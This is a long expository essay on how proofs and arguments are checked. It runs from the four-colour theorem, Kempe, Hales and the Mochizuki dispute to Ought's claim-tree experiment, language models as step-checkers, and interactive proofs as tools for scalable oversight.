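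Some informal steps also don't look like inferences between sentences. Larvor argues in *How to think about informal proofs* (2011) that such proofs depend on their content as well as their logical form, and that many include actions on things other than propositions. Silvia De Toffoli and Valeria Giardino describe proofs in topology in which the reader has to imagine deforming a shape. De Toffoli later introduced the term *simil-proof* for an argument that experts can share, that meets their field's standards, and that some of them have accepted after checking its parts. A simil-proof may contain a mistake nobody has noticed, but on her account a mathematician who believes a theorem because of a simil-proof is still justified.

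Azzouni and De Toffoli are partly answering different questions. Azzouni's view is more useful to someone who doubts a particular step, because it implies that they should expand that step until they either resolve the doubt or find that the step fails. De Toffoli's view better describes everyone else, who accept the theorem long before anyone has expanded any of the steps.

### Whether a person must be able to survey the proof

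In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ, a result known as the four-colour theorem. A computer checked well over a thousand configurations, far too many for a person to check. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko responded in 1979 that a proof has to be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can review and verify all of it. He argued that since nobody could do this for the four-colour theorem, anyone who accepts it must also accept a new idea of proof that allows something like an experiment into mathematics.

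Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Martian mathematicians, one of whom is a genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way. Then he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the Martians, who have learned to trust him, start accepting "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought citing a computer was much the same.

Paul Teller replied that people need surveyability to *recognise* a proof, but that an argument can be a proof whether or not anyone recognises it. On his view, a computer extends our means of checking proofs without changing what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that long calculations by hand also rest on an empirical assumption, that the person calculating made no mistakes. Andersen has since given a more modest definition in *The Social Epistemology of Mathematical Proof* (2021),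 where she calls proofs surveyable in the sense that different experts can check them step by step. She says that the community accepts a proof only after a number of experts have checked it.

A dispute over a much longer proof has now made these positions harder to defend. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* predicted that if the code withstood scrutiny, mathematicians would probably accept the result before anybody fully understood it. The next day the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths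 groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported the Fields medallist James Maynard's remark that no human yet fully understood the proof.

Teller seems right that people have good reason to believe the theorem, but Tymoczko was right that something has changed. A referee who goes through a proof by hand may learn why the theorem is true and which premises matter. A certificate doesn't provide that understanding, and an accompanying paper may not either. Hindustan Times reports that after OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thought the code probably did contain a correct solution. If so,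 people studying the paper were studying a different argument from the one the machine had checked.

### What experts do when they read a proof

In 2008 Keith Weber watched eight mathematicians judge purported proofs. To check a doubtful step, they sometimes constructed a rigorous argument, sometimes reasoned informally, and sometimes just tried examples. How they checked also depended on whether they thought a student or a mathematician had written the proof. In 2011 Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos interviewed nine mathematicians about reading published work. They described *zooming out* to see the overall method and *zooming in* to fill gaps line by line. They also said they often read a proof for ideas they could use in their own research, so some readers of a widely read proof may not have checked it.

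In a 2012 study, Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they judged short purported proofs, rather than asking them how they read. The students spent proportionately more time on surface features, such as the algebra. The mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock took as a sign that they were working out the unstated warrant, in Toulmin's sense, for each step. Inglis and Alcock later disagreed with another pair of researchers about whether mathematicians skim a proof before reading it closely. They saw no sign of skimming, but their proofs were only a few lines long, so there was little to skim.

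The mathematicians also disagreed with one another about which of these short proofs were valid. The four researchers followed this up together in 2013 by asking 109 mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. In essence it starts from a formula that holds whenever $k \neq -1$,

$$\int_1^x t^k\,dt = \frac{x^{k+1}-1}{k+1},$$

lets $k$ approach $-1$, observes that the right-hand side approaches $\ln x$, and concludes that the integral of $1/t$ is $\ln x$. The conclusion is correct. But the argument needs an unstated premise, that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit:

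$$\lim_{k\to -1}\int_1^x t^k\,dt = \int_1^x \lim_{k\to -1} t^k\,dt.$$

This is true for these functions but not for some others. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether the argument was a valid proof, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. They were not necessarily careless, because someone who knows that the exchange is harmless here can regard it as an ordinary enthymematic gap, while someone who teaches students to justify every such exchange will regard it as the whole difficulty. Still, a checker may get different answers from different mathematicians about whether a proof is valid.

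Training seems to help with scientific arguments too. *How to evaluate an argument like a scientist* (Jarrett, 2016) describes an experiment by Sarah von der Mühlen and colleagues with 20 psychologists, all advanced doctoral students or postdocs, and 20 first-year psychology students. Each person read two texts of about 400 words on smoking and addiction and judged which arguments were plausible. They were told to ignore their own knowledge and opinions.

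| Approximate percentages | Psychologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility judgements that were correct | 80 | 70 |
| Weak arguments spotted | nearly 80 | 60 |
| Judgements based on consistency or fallacies | over 40 | 12 |
| Judgements based on intuition or prior opinion | 27 | 43 |

The psychologists were also better at identifying warrants. But they took longer and may have been more willing to follow the instructions, and people who go on to doctoral research may already have been good at this. The weak arguments had faults such as circularity or overgeneralisation, which a careful reader can find in the text. The heart-drug argument had no such fault, so skill at finding them would not have been enough to reject it.

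### Kempe's two swaps

Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. Its flaw was an unstated premise.

Kempe knew that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He planned to remove that country, colour the rest of the map with four colours, and put the country back. This works immediately if its neighbours use only three colours. If they used all four, Kempe needed to free one, and for this he used *chains*, connected patches of countries in only two colours. Swapping the two colours across a whole patch always leaves a legal colouring.

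In the hard case, the country in the middle has five neighbours, coloured blue, red, green, yellow and red in order around it. If no blue-green chain connects the blue neighbour to the green one, swapping blue and green in the blue neighbour's patch frees blue for the middle country. The same goes for blue and yellow. So suppose both chains exist. The blue-green chain separates the first red neighbour from the yellow one, so Kempe can swap red and yellow in the first red neighbour's patch without changing the yellow neighbour. Likewise, the blue-yellow chain separates the second red neighbour from the green one, so he can swap red and green in the second red neighbour's patch. Now no neighbour is red, so the middle country can be coloured red.

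Each swap is legitimate by itself. Kempe also needed the premise that the second is still legitimate after the first, which can be false. If the two walls cross, the first swap can turn some yellow countries in the second wall red and leave a hole in it. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890 with a map of 25 countries. Later mathematicians showed that a map of nine is enough.

The mistake in Kempe's proof could be found only by testing his *method* on a map. Testing the theorem itself would never have exposed it, because the theorem is true and every map can be coloured. Dreher and Heinze (2018) cite a survey in which 40 German mathematicians said, on average, that they frequently accept a theorem whose proof was published long ago and has not been contradicted. This common habit has a weakness, because Kempe's proof was already in roughly that position by 1889, and the absence of a contradiction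 was no evidence that his argument worked.

### Hales's tired referees

In 1998 Thomas Hales, working with Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a greater share of space than the way grocers stack oranges. That arrangement fills $\pi/\sqrt{18}$ of the space, or about 74%. The proof combined hundreds of pages of text with a very large amount of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After about four years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of it, and the editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy.

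The journal published the main paper in 2005. By then Hales had started working on a formal proof that a machine could check, which he and a large group of collaborators finished in 2014. During that work, they published a list of errata to the original text. The referees had been right to trust the theorem, but they had missed mistakes in the text.

Their report shows what a checker should say when the checking stops early. The referees had found no particular step to object to, but they had not finished checking, and they stated this separately from their strong overall impression. A plain "accept" would have led later readers to believe that somebody had checked everything.

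### Mochizuki's disputed corollary

The *abc* conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy $a+b=c$. Let $\operatorname{rad}(abc)$ be the product of the distinct primes that divide $a$, $b$ or $c$. The conjecture says that for every $\varepsilon>0$, only finitely many such triples satisfy

$$c > \operatorname{rad}(abc)^{1+\varepsilon}.$$

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture using his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory. Other number theorists found the papers extremely hard to read. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing them with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They then reported a serious defect in the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, which they said small changes would not repair. Mochizuki answered that they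 had simplified his theory by treating as identical objects that it keeps distinct.

The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal that Mochizuki edits. *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020) reports the editors' statement that he took no part in the decision. Publication did little to settle the dispute. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argues that both sides are wrong. He says the proof needs many different versions of a certain structure, and Mochizuki never properly establishes that they exist. He also says Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that such versions cannot exist.

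The most careful attempt to find out what is missing comes from Project LANA (2026), a group that includes Hoshi and several specialists in formal proof. They hoped to translate the disputed step into Lean. At their first long meeting, in February 2025, they ran into what they came to call the "wall", and could not tell whether they had misunderstood the argument or the argument had a problem. A year later they had turned the wall into an explicit question. Mochizuki computes the size of one object in two ways, directly and by a long reconstruction, and the inequality he wants follows if the two constructions agree. LANA write the missing statement as

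$$\eta_q = \eta^{\mathrm{anab}}_S \quad\text{for some suitable } S,$$

where each $\eta$ is the comparison map that one construction produces and $S$ is a choice made along the way. They believe that the *abc* conjecture would follow from this statement. They have no proof of it, and say that it is not obviously false.

LANA's report also shows how a single imprecise word can conceal a gap in a proof. Mochizuki writes that the output of his procedure is "linked" to its input by isomorphisms, which are maps showing that two objects have the same structure. But in LANA's simplified version of the theory, any two objects of the relevant type are isomorphic, so the link exists automatically and stating it adds no information. The step needs a more precise meaning of "linked".

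LANA agree with Scholze and Stix about where the problem is, but not about what it is. In their 2018 report, Scholze and Stix described a diagram of identifications that contradict one another, and said that repairing it would make the final inequality too weak to be useful. LANA accept that the diagram fails but think that Mochizuki's argument doesn't use it. If LANA are right, Scholze and Stix, two of the field's best mathematicians, refuted a reconstruction that left out features the argument was meant to use.

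The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. LANA suspend judgement on whether anyone has proved the conjecture this way, and ZEN University's *Project LANA: Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) says they have not ruled out either a real gap or their own lack of understanding. Many members think the original paper contains no proof that could be formalised, but the group did not fully agree on this. Mochizuki's *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) treats the objections as misunderstandings, and in April 2026 he presented skeletal Lean code for the disputed step. LANA say the code they have examined from his side still has many unproved parts. Most specialists regard the conjecture as open, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*.

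The step as written is not acceptable by Easwaran's test, because relevant experts have tried for more than a year to fill the gap and have not succeeded. Their failure is a good reason not to accept the proof, but it is weak evidence that the gap can't be filled and hardly any evidence that the conjecture is false.

### What an outsider can borrow

An outsider can try special cases, as Weber's mathematicians did, provided they test the step as well as the conclusion. Kempe's proof had a faulty step but a true conclusion, so testing only the conclusion would not have exposed the error. For the calculus argument, an outsider can look for functions for which the limit and the integral can't be swapped. If any exist, the argument needs a reason why the swap is valid for its own functions.

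It also helps to find the new or difficult part of the argument. In Kempe's proof, a country with three neighbours needs no swap and a country with four needs at most one swap, so the case that requires two deserves most of the attention. LANA did the same on a much larger scale, treating much of Mochizuki's earlier work as a black box and spending their time on one corollary.

Experts often test a claimed breakthrough against known obstacles. In 2017 the computer scientist Norbert Blum posted a proof that P is not equal to NP, which would mean that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Readers soon noticed that his method, if it worked, would also show that a function studied by Éva Tardos was hard to compute, but computer scientists already had a fast way to compute it. Readers could therefore tell that the proof was wrong without finding the faulty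 line. Blum withdrew it within weeks.

Anyone can ask whether an argument would prove too much, but to use that question against Blum's argument, a reader had to know about Tardos's function. Outsiders can learn the experts' questions much more easily than they can learn the examples that make those questions effective, or learn to tell which omitted steps are routine. They also have to simplify an argument heavily before they can follow it, so they may check a different argument from the one presented. According to LANA, this happened even to Scholze and Stix.

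## Splitting the argument into steps small enough to judge

An outsider who simplifies a long argument in order to follow it may end up checking a different argument. *Decomposition* keeps the full argument but divides the work. The checker splits the argument into steps and gives each step to a different person, who only has to judge whether it follows from the statements it uses and doesn't need to know what the whole argument is about. If every step is easy to judge and everyone agrees that theirs follows, the group has checked an argument that none of them could have followed alone.

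Splitting an argument into small steps appeals to researchers in scalable oversight because longer arguments then need more judges rather than cleverer ones, and the judges could be copies of a weaker AI system that people already trust. But the judges have to be very reliable, and the steps have to include everything the conclusion depends on.

### How small doubts add up

Suppose an argument has $n$ steps, each step is right with probability $p$, and whether one step is right has no bearing on the others. The probability that all of them are right is $p^n$. For a hundred steps that are each 99% likely to be right, that gives

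$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

A checker who wants to be 90% sure of all hundred steps must be about 99.9% sure of each one.

The figure of 0.37 depends heavily on the steps being independent. If the only doubt is about one measurement that every step uses, the steps are right or wrong together, and the chance that all are right is 99%. If the errors never coincide and exactly one step is always wrong, that chance is zero. Adams's rule of adding up the doubts allows for this worst case, so with a hundred doubts of 1% it guarantees nothing. A conclusion can be true even if a step is wrong, so none of these figures is the chance that the conclusion is true.

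The judges make mistakes too, and the effect depends on how the checker combines their verdicts. The obvious rule is to reject the argument if anyone rejects a step. If judges wrongly reject 1% of good steps, this rule rejects a flawless hundred-step argument 63% of the time. Now suppose that one step is bad and that a judge would miss the error 30% of the time. The group accepts the argument only if that judge misses the error and the other 99 all approve their steps, which happens about 11% of the time. So under this rule, a long argument is more likely to suffer a false rejection than a false acceptance. Asking several people about each step reduces careless slips, but not mistakes that they would all make. (Whether the checker needs to look at all hundred steps is a separate question, about sampling.)

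The calculation also assumes that the error is in a step that somebody judges, and nobody judges a premise that isn't written down.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

In 2020 Ought, a non-profit research organisation, published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which tested this idea with human judges. An expert, here someone who had read a whole film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about the review that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built a *claim tree* to support it. In the full version, a few subclaims supported the main claim, and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

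Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the tree. Some gave the probability that a subclaim was true given the quotations. Others assumed that all the subclaims were true and gave the probability that the main claim was. One weak step was enough to reject the claim. Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. The analysis used 2,722 judgments.

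For comparison, some judges saw only the main claim, and others saw the main claim with quotations but no subclaims. Judges who saw only the claim couldn't tell true claims from false ones. When they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly.

Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so Ought combined their answers. It took a chosen percentile of the answers for each step and accepted the step if that value was above a chosen threshold. The results depended heavily on both the percentile and the threshold. In the table, *precision* is the share of accepted claims that were true, *recall* is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted, and *accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that were right.

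| What judges saw, and the settings | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only, fitted settings | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations, fitted settings | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Full tree, fitted settings | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Full tree, 25th percentile above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Full tree, median above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Ought chose the fitted settings after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall with precision above 0.80. For the full tree, the procedure accepted a step if the 1st percentile of the answers, roughly the most sceptical judge's answer, was above 23%. It then accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. This is only weak evidence that the procedure is a cautious but useful checker, because the same fitting gave perfect precision to people who had seen no evidence (first row). The fitting found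 settings that accepted just two claims for them, both of which happened to be true. With other settings, four in ten of the claims that judges accepted from the full trees were false.

The experiment can't show that subclaims helped, either. The difference between the second and third rows is small, and some people judging full trees saw more text. Many participants also judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments from people who said it affected them. Ought presented the results as exploratory and listed most of these problems itself.

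### The missing evidence that judges overlooked

Ought looked at the trees that passed with the 25th percentile above 50% to see why judges accepted false claims. It counted nine false acceptances, although the precision of 0.60 in the table implies eight. In eight of the nine, judges had failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence behind it.

One claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached a global audience even though China had banned the film. In simplified form, the tree offered four subclaims:

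- The reviewer emphasises what the film says politically about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The step from these four points to the claim also needs the premise that the reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's political statement in particular. That premise was false, because the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. Someone can be glad that a film is spreading without being glad about everything in it. The four points together sound like the claim because three are about politics and the fourth is about being pleased.

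The gap could still be found after the argument was split. The people who judged the top step had the four subclaims and the main claim in front of them, a few sentences in all, and were asked whether the claim followed. They seem to have supplied the missing premise without noticing. The second expert had read the review and could have explained the problem, but was allowed only to quote the review, and no passage in it stated what the argument had left out. Ought suggested letting experts make their own claims in rebuttals, but had not yet tried this.

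Missing evidence was not necessarily the only difficulty in the eight cases. Ought could list several causes for each tree, and in seven of the nine it blamed both overlooked evidence and a step that was too complicated. Smaller steps might have helped. One judge would have had only "the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading" and "the reviewer is excited that its political statement is spreading" to compare, and the difference would have been easier to see. But whoever draws up the steps has to think of separating those two statements, and an arguer who hadn't noticed the difference would have no reason to.

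Other false claims got through because the fact that refuted them was somewhere else in the review. One claim said that a film was about high-school activists, and the tree quoted the reviewer calling the characters "kids" and "brats". Ebert meant that they were immature adults. Several remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a character was a college graduate, but no short quotation conveyed it. Let $S$ be a false claim of this kind, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the whole review. Ought describes the situation as

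$$\Pr(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad \Pr(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

A judge who sees only $q$ and leans towards accepting $S$ is reasoning well. The barge that hit the pier has the same effect on the bridge argument.

### Language models as judges of steps

Human judges are slow, and most work on judging steps now uses language models, usually on mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential example from 2023, in which Hunter Lightman and colleagues trained a model on people's verdicts about individual steps. They released 800,000 of these verdicts. Their system solved 78% of test questions from a set of competition problems, substantially more than one trained only on whether final answers were right. This is good evidence that feedback on steps helps produce right answers, but less direct evidence that the model's own verdicts on steps are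 reliable, because a score for final answers doesn't measure how often the model approved a bad step.

A model that judges a step also has to know which earlier statements the step uses. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, make this a separate task. For a solution with steps $s_1, \dots, s_t$, they define the premises of step $s_k$ as a smallest set

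$$P_k \subseteq \{s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}\}$$

from which a checker can verify $s_k$. If anyone removes a member of the set, the step can no longer be verified. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. A language model reads the solution up to each step and lists that step's premises.
2. The model checks the step on its own for mathematical errors.
3. The model checks whether the step is logically consistent with its premises, without seeing the rest of the solution.
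4. A program follows the links and marks every step that looks correct but has a faulty premise.

Mukherjee and colleagues call the faults found in the last stage *accumulation errors*. If step 3 gets a price wrong and step 7 correctly doubles it, the result of step 7 is still wrong. A model given the whole solution rarely detects such errors, as the table shows for wrong solutions to school mathematics problems.

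| Steps classified correctly (%) | Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, whole solution | GPT-4o, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 96.8 | 88.8 | 95.8 | 94.2 |
| Steps with an error of their own | 60.9 | 75.3 | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| Accumulation errors | 12.0 | 57.5 | 13.2 | 44.9 |

When a model sees only the premises of a step, it approves fewer steps. It finds more of the errors but also wrongly rejects more of the correct steps, although GPT-4o's accuracy on correct steps falls very little. Much of the improvement on accumulation errors comes from the program, which only has to follow the links between premises and steps. Those links are fairly good, since the larger models found about 90% of the premises or more across four datasets. The answer key is not fully reliable because another language model, o1-preview, wrote it. Two of the researchers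 checked 71 of its annotations by hand and disagreed with four about premises and five about errors.

In the same experiment, GPT-4o, using premises, classified 87% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors, but only 65% in solutions with naturally occurring errors. A checker tested on planted errors is therefore likely to do worse in real use.

The definition of $P_k$ allows only earlier written steps as premises, so if a step needs an unstated premise, no set $P_k$ is enough to verify it and a strict checker would reject it. A check for consistency is weaker and can miss the gap. For example, "the bridge will hold today" is consistent with "the bridge carried 40 tonnes yesterday" but doesn't follow from it. To find the gap, the model would have to check whether the premises could be true and the step false. It would then also reject many ordinary solutions, because people and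 language models constantly leave out harmless steps.

### Whether models find the errors that experts find

Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* to distinguish judges who find the flaw in an argument from those who reject the argument for a bad reason, which an answer key with only verdicts can't do. It has five groups of long solutions, some correct and some flawed, and for most of the flawed ones it records where the error is or what it is.

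The flaws come from different sources. In the medical set, clinicians reviewed answers that an older model, GPT-4, had given to difficult exam questions, spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. A mathematics and science set contains flaws that GPT-4 inserted and the researchers then reviewed. In the graduate science set, experts edited deceptive solutions so that a non-expert could be fooled even after searching the internet. Another set includes arguments about whether computer programs work. Specialists reviewed every sentence of the arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar.

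For the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues tested models up to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which date from the first half of 2025. Newer systems would probably score higher. The best model's F1 score for telling correct from flawed material ranged from 0.80 in graduate science to 0.98 for programs. The next table shows how often the best model found the same error as the experts.

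| Material | Best model (%) | Comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 80.4 | 34.4, one clinician |
| Graduate science | 69.1 | 78.5, o3 with the correct solution |
| Mathematics and science theorems | 87.4 | 90.5, o3 with the correct solution |
| Arguments about programs | 76.8 | 59.6, human experts |
| Arguments with the right verdict for a wrong reason | 40.1 | 26.4, human experts |
| Law | 81.9 | 58.7, human experts |
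| Lojban | 86.6 | 86.7, one human expert |
| Surgery | 81.9 | 84.6, three clinicians voting |

On these results, a single human expert would be a worse checker than the model in several subjects. The 34.4% for the medical questions is a weak standard to beat, though, because clinicians often disagreed on them. A language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which may have favoured some ways of describing errors.

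The fifth row is the most worrying for anyone checking an argument. It covers arguments that reached the right verdict about a program but gave a faulty reason for it, like Kempe's bad proof of a true theorem. The best model found the fault only 40% of the time. Human experts did worse, though they also disagreed with one another about what the faults were. Recchia and colleagues suggest that flaws are easier to find when the final answer is wrong. One explanation is that a model can often work out the answer itself, see that the argument gives a different one, and look for the mistake. That wouldn't help with a problem the model can't solve, which is when a checker most needs the argument to be right.

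The scores also show little about unstated premises. The experts who wrote the science solutions had to make the first error unambiguous, so that other experts would agree on which step it was in. This makes the scoring fair, but a premise missing from the whole argument can't be assigned to a step. The sentence-by-sentence reviews are somewhat better, because reviewers could also mark a sentence as true but misleading. However, the published scores don't separate those cases from plain mistakes.

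### Scoring a network by predicted verdicts

Another proposal would keep human judgment as the standard without asking people to judge every step. In *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, Tor Økland Barstad imagines a future AI system that has to present its whole argument as a network. Each node is an assumption or a single step of reasoning. Other systems predict whether human reviewers would agree with each node, and a scoring rule combines the predictions. People can test the predictions by reviewing some of the nodes.

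The rule could give extra weight to reviewers who are hard to fool. If 1% of them would reject a node when they normally reject fewer than 0.1%, that node deserves attention. The rule could also reward an argument with several independent routes to its conclusion. One suggested method gives each node a chance of being wrong, simulates the network many times, and counts how often the remaining nodes are enough to support the conclusion. This is a sensible way to handle the accumulated risk of error across a hundred steps, because one bad step would no longer invalidate the whole argument.

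Barstad proposes a test of the scoring rule itself, in which AI systems compete to build high-scoring networks for contradictory conclusions, such as P = NP and P ≠ NP. If they succeed for both, the rule has what he calls *wiggle room*, and a high score is no reason to believe a conclusion. If they fail, the rule has passed a demanding test, though he accepts that low wiggle room doesn't guarantee good output.

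The proposal also suggests that reviewers could say whether a list contains all the assumptions an argument relies on. That is the right question, but a prediction of the reviewers' answer can be no better than the answer itself. The test works worst when reviewers share a false belief. In 1985 many cardiologists might have agreed that the case for suppressing extra heartbeats was complete. They would also have rejected a network arguing that the drugs kill people, unless it included new evidence. The scoring rule would then have shown little wiggle room on this question while giving the wrong conclusion a high score. Barstad wrote the proposal for systems that did not yet exist and offered no experiment.

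### Reasoning that does not divide cleanly

A more basic objection is that some reasoning can't be divided without losing part of it. Critics usually raise this against a larger scheme, in which a person with a few minutes to answer a question can give subquestions to helpers, who can give subquestions to their own helpers, and so on without limit. They compare the scheme to an infinite bureaucracy and question why it would work better than a finite one.

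Their main argument is that good places to divide a problem are scarce. A production line works because somebody found a way to split the job so each worker needs to know very little about the others' work. For most new problems, nobody has found such a split. One engineer described teams of ten in which everyone had to keep explaining things to everyone else, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm. He thought that replacing them with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time would ruin the project.

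The critics also worry about how each helper chooses which answers to pass up the tree. A persuasive answer can be chosen again and again whether or not it is true. In a very large tree, the answers that reach the top may therefore be unusually persuasive, even if every helper is honest.

Defenders of decomposition reply that real bureaucracies suffer from rivalry between people who want different things, which copies of one AI system might avoid. The copies could also learn an elaborate procedure for working together once and use it everywhere, whereas an organisation has to train each new employee. They add that the tree could be far larger than any human institution. The argument from size is weak, since organisations tend to get worse as they grow, and nobody has shown that the trend reverses at some enormous size. The argument about learning a procedure once is stronger, and one critic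 accepted it but added that supporters should then be testing such procedures on people.

The objection matters less for checking an argument than for solving a problem, because an argument is already divided into lines. But some of the loss remains. Ought's judges rejected some true claims, and ambiguous or indirect evidence was one cause in six of the twelve false rejections. A reviewer may use a whole paragraph of description to show that a film is good, though no single sentence conveys much alone. Someone who sees only two short quotations from that paragraph may reasonably say that the claim is unsupported, even though it would be clear to someone who read the whole paragraph.

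One critic was much more optimistic about splitting up mathematical arguments than about splitting up anything involving the physical world. That seems right, since mathematicians can usually state exactly what a step depends on, but they don't always do so. If a checker had given Kempe's two colour swaps to two different people, each could have correctly approved their own swap without having to ask whether the first swap spoils the second.

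## Deciding how many checks are enough

Even when an argument divides cleanly into steps, a checker may not have time to check them all. Sometimes they can test the result instead. Otherwise they may have to check a random sample of steps, and they need to know how many are enough.

### Results a checker can test directly

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that $2^{67}-1$ is not a prime number:

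$$2^{67}-1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287.$$

Finding these factors took Cole a very long time, but anyone can multiply them in an afternoon. The checker doesn't need to know how Cole found them, and a mistake in his method wouldn't matter. But multiplying shows only that the number has these factors. If Cole had claimed a complete prime factorization, the checker would also need to know that both factors are prime.

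Direct tests work well for claims that something exists. You can show that some timetable fits everyone's commitments by producing one, but showing that no such timetable exists usually takes an argument.

Some tests rely on chance. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check a claimed product of two matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the school method takes $n^3$ multiplications. To test whether $AB = C$, the checker instead does the following:

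1. Choose a column $t$ of $n$ numbers, tossing a coin to make each one 0 or 1.
2. Calculate $Bt$, and then $A(Bt)$.
3. Calculate $Ct$.
4. Reject the claim if the two results differ.

This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, which for $n = 1{,}000$ is three million instead of a billion. A correct product always passes. Suppose that the correct product and the claimed one are

$$AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}.$$

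The wrong entry is in the second column, so it affects the result only if the second coin toss gives 1. The test therefore exposes it half the time.

A wrong product of any size fails the check at least half the time. If the product is wrong, $D = AB - C$ has some nonzero entry $D_{jk}$. Once every coin toss except the one for $t_k$ is fixed, the $j$th number in $Dt$ is a constant plus $D_{jk}t_k$. It therefore takes different values for $t_k = 0$ and $t_k = 1$, and at most one of them can be zero. The chance that a wrong product passes 20 independent checks is below one in a million.

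If one entry in a million is wrong, a checker who recalculates one entry at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the mistake, while one run of Freivalds' test has at least an even chance. The test takes $A$ and $B$ as given, so if someone copied the wrong figures into $A$, the product can pass every time and still be useless.

### Interactive proofs and proofs read in a few places

Freivalds' test needs no help from whoever produced the answer, but in an *interactive proof* the checker also asks them questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an interactive proof as a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. An honest prover must be able to get the verifier to accept a true statement, and no prover, however clever or dishonest, may get it to accept a false one except with a small probability,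 called the protocol's false-acceptance bound.

Suppose a prover claims that two colas taste different, and the verifier can't taste any difference. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the colas, pours it into a plain cup, and asks which it is. A prover who can't tell them apart has a 50% chance of being right each time, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The verifier can therefore become convinced of a difference that they still can't taste. But the test shows only that the prover can tell the cups apart. It is an unstated premise that the prover does this by taste, and it would be false if one cola were visibly fizzier and the prover were going by that.

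Interactive proofs can establish much more than this. Around 1990, computer scientists proved that such proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if solving it would take far too long.

A *probabilistically checkable proof* requires no conversation between prover and verifier. The prover rewrites the whole proof in a longer form, and the verifier reads a few randomly chosen places. In an ordinary proof, these checks could easily miss one bad line among thousands. The rewriting uses an error-correcting code so that one error affects many places. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines such a code as a map from a message to a longer string such that any two of the resulting strings differ in many positions.

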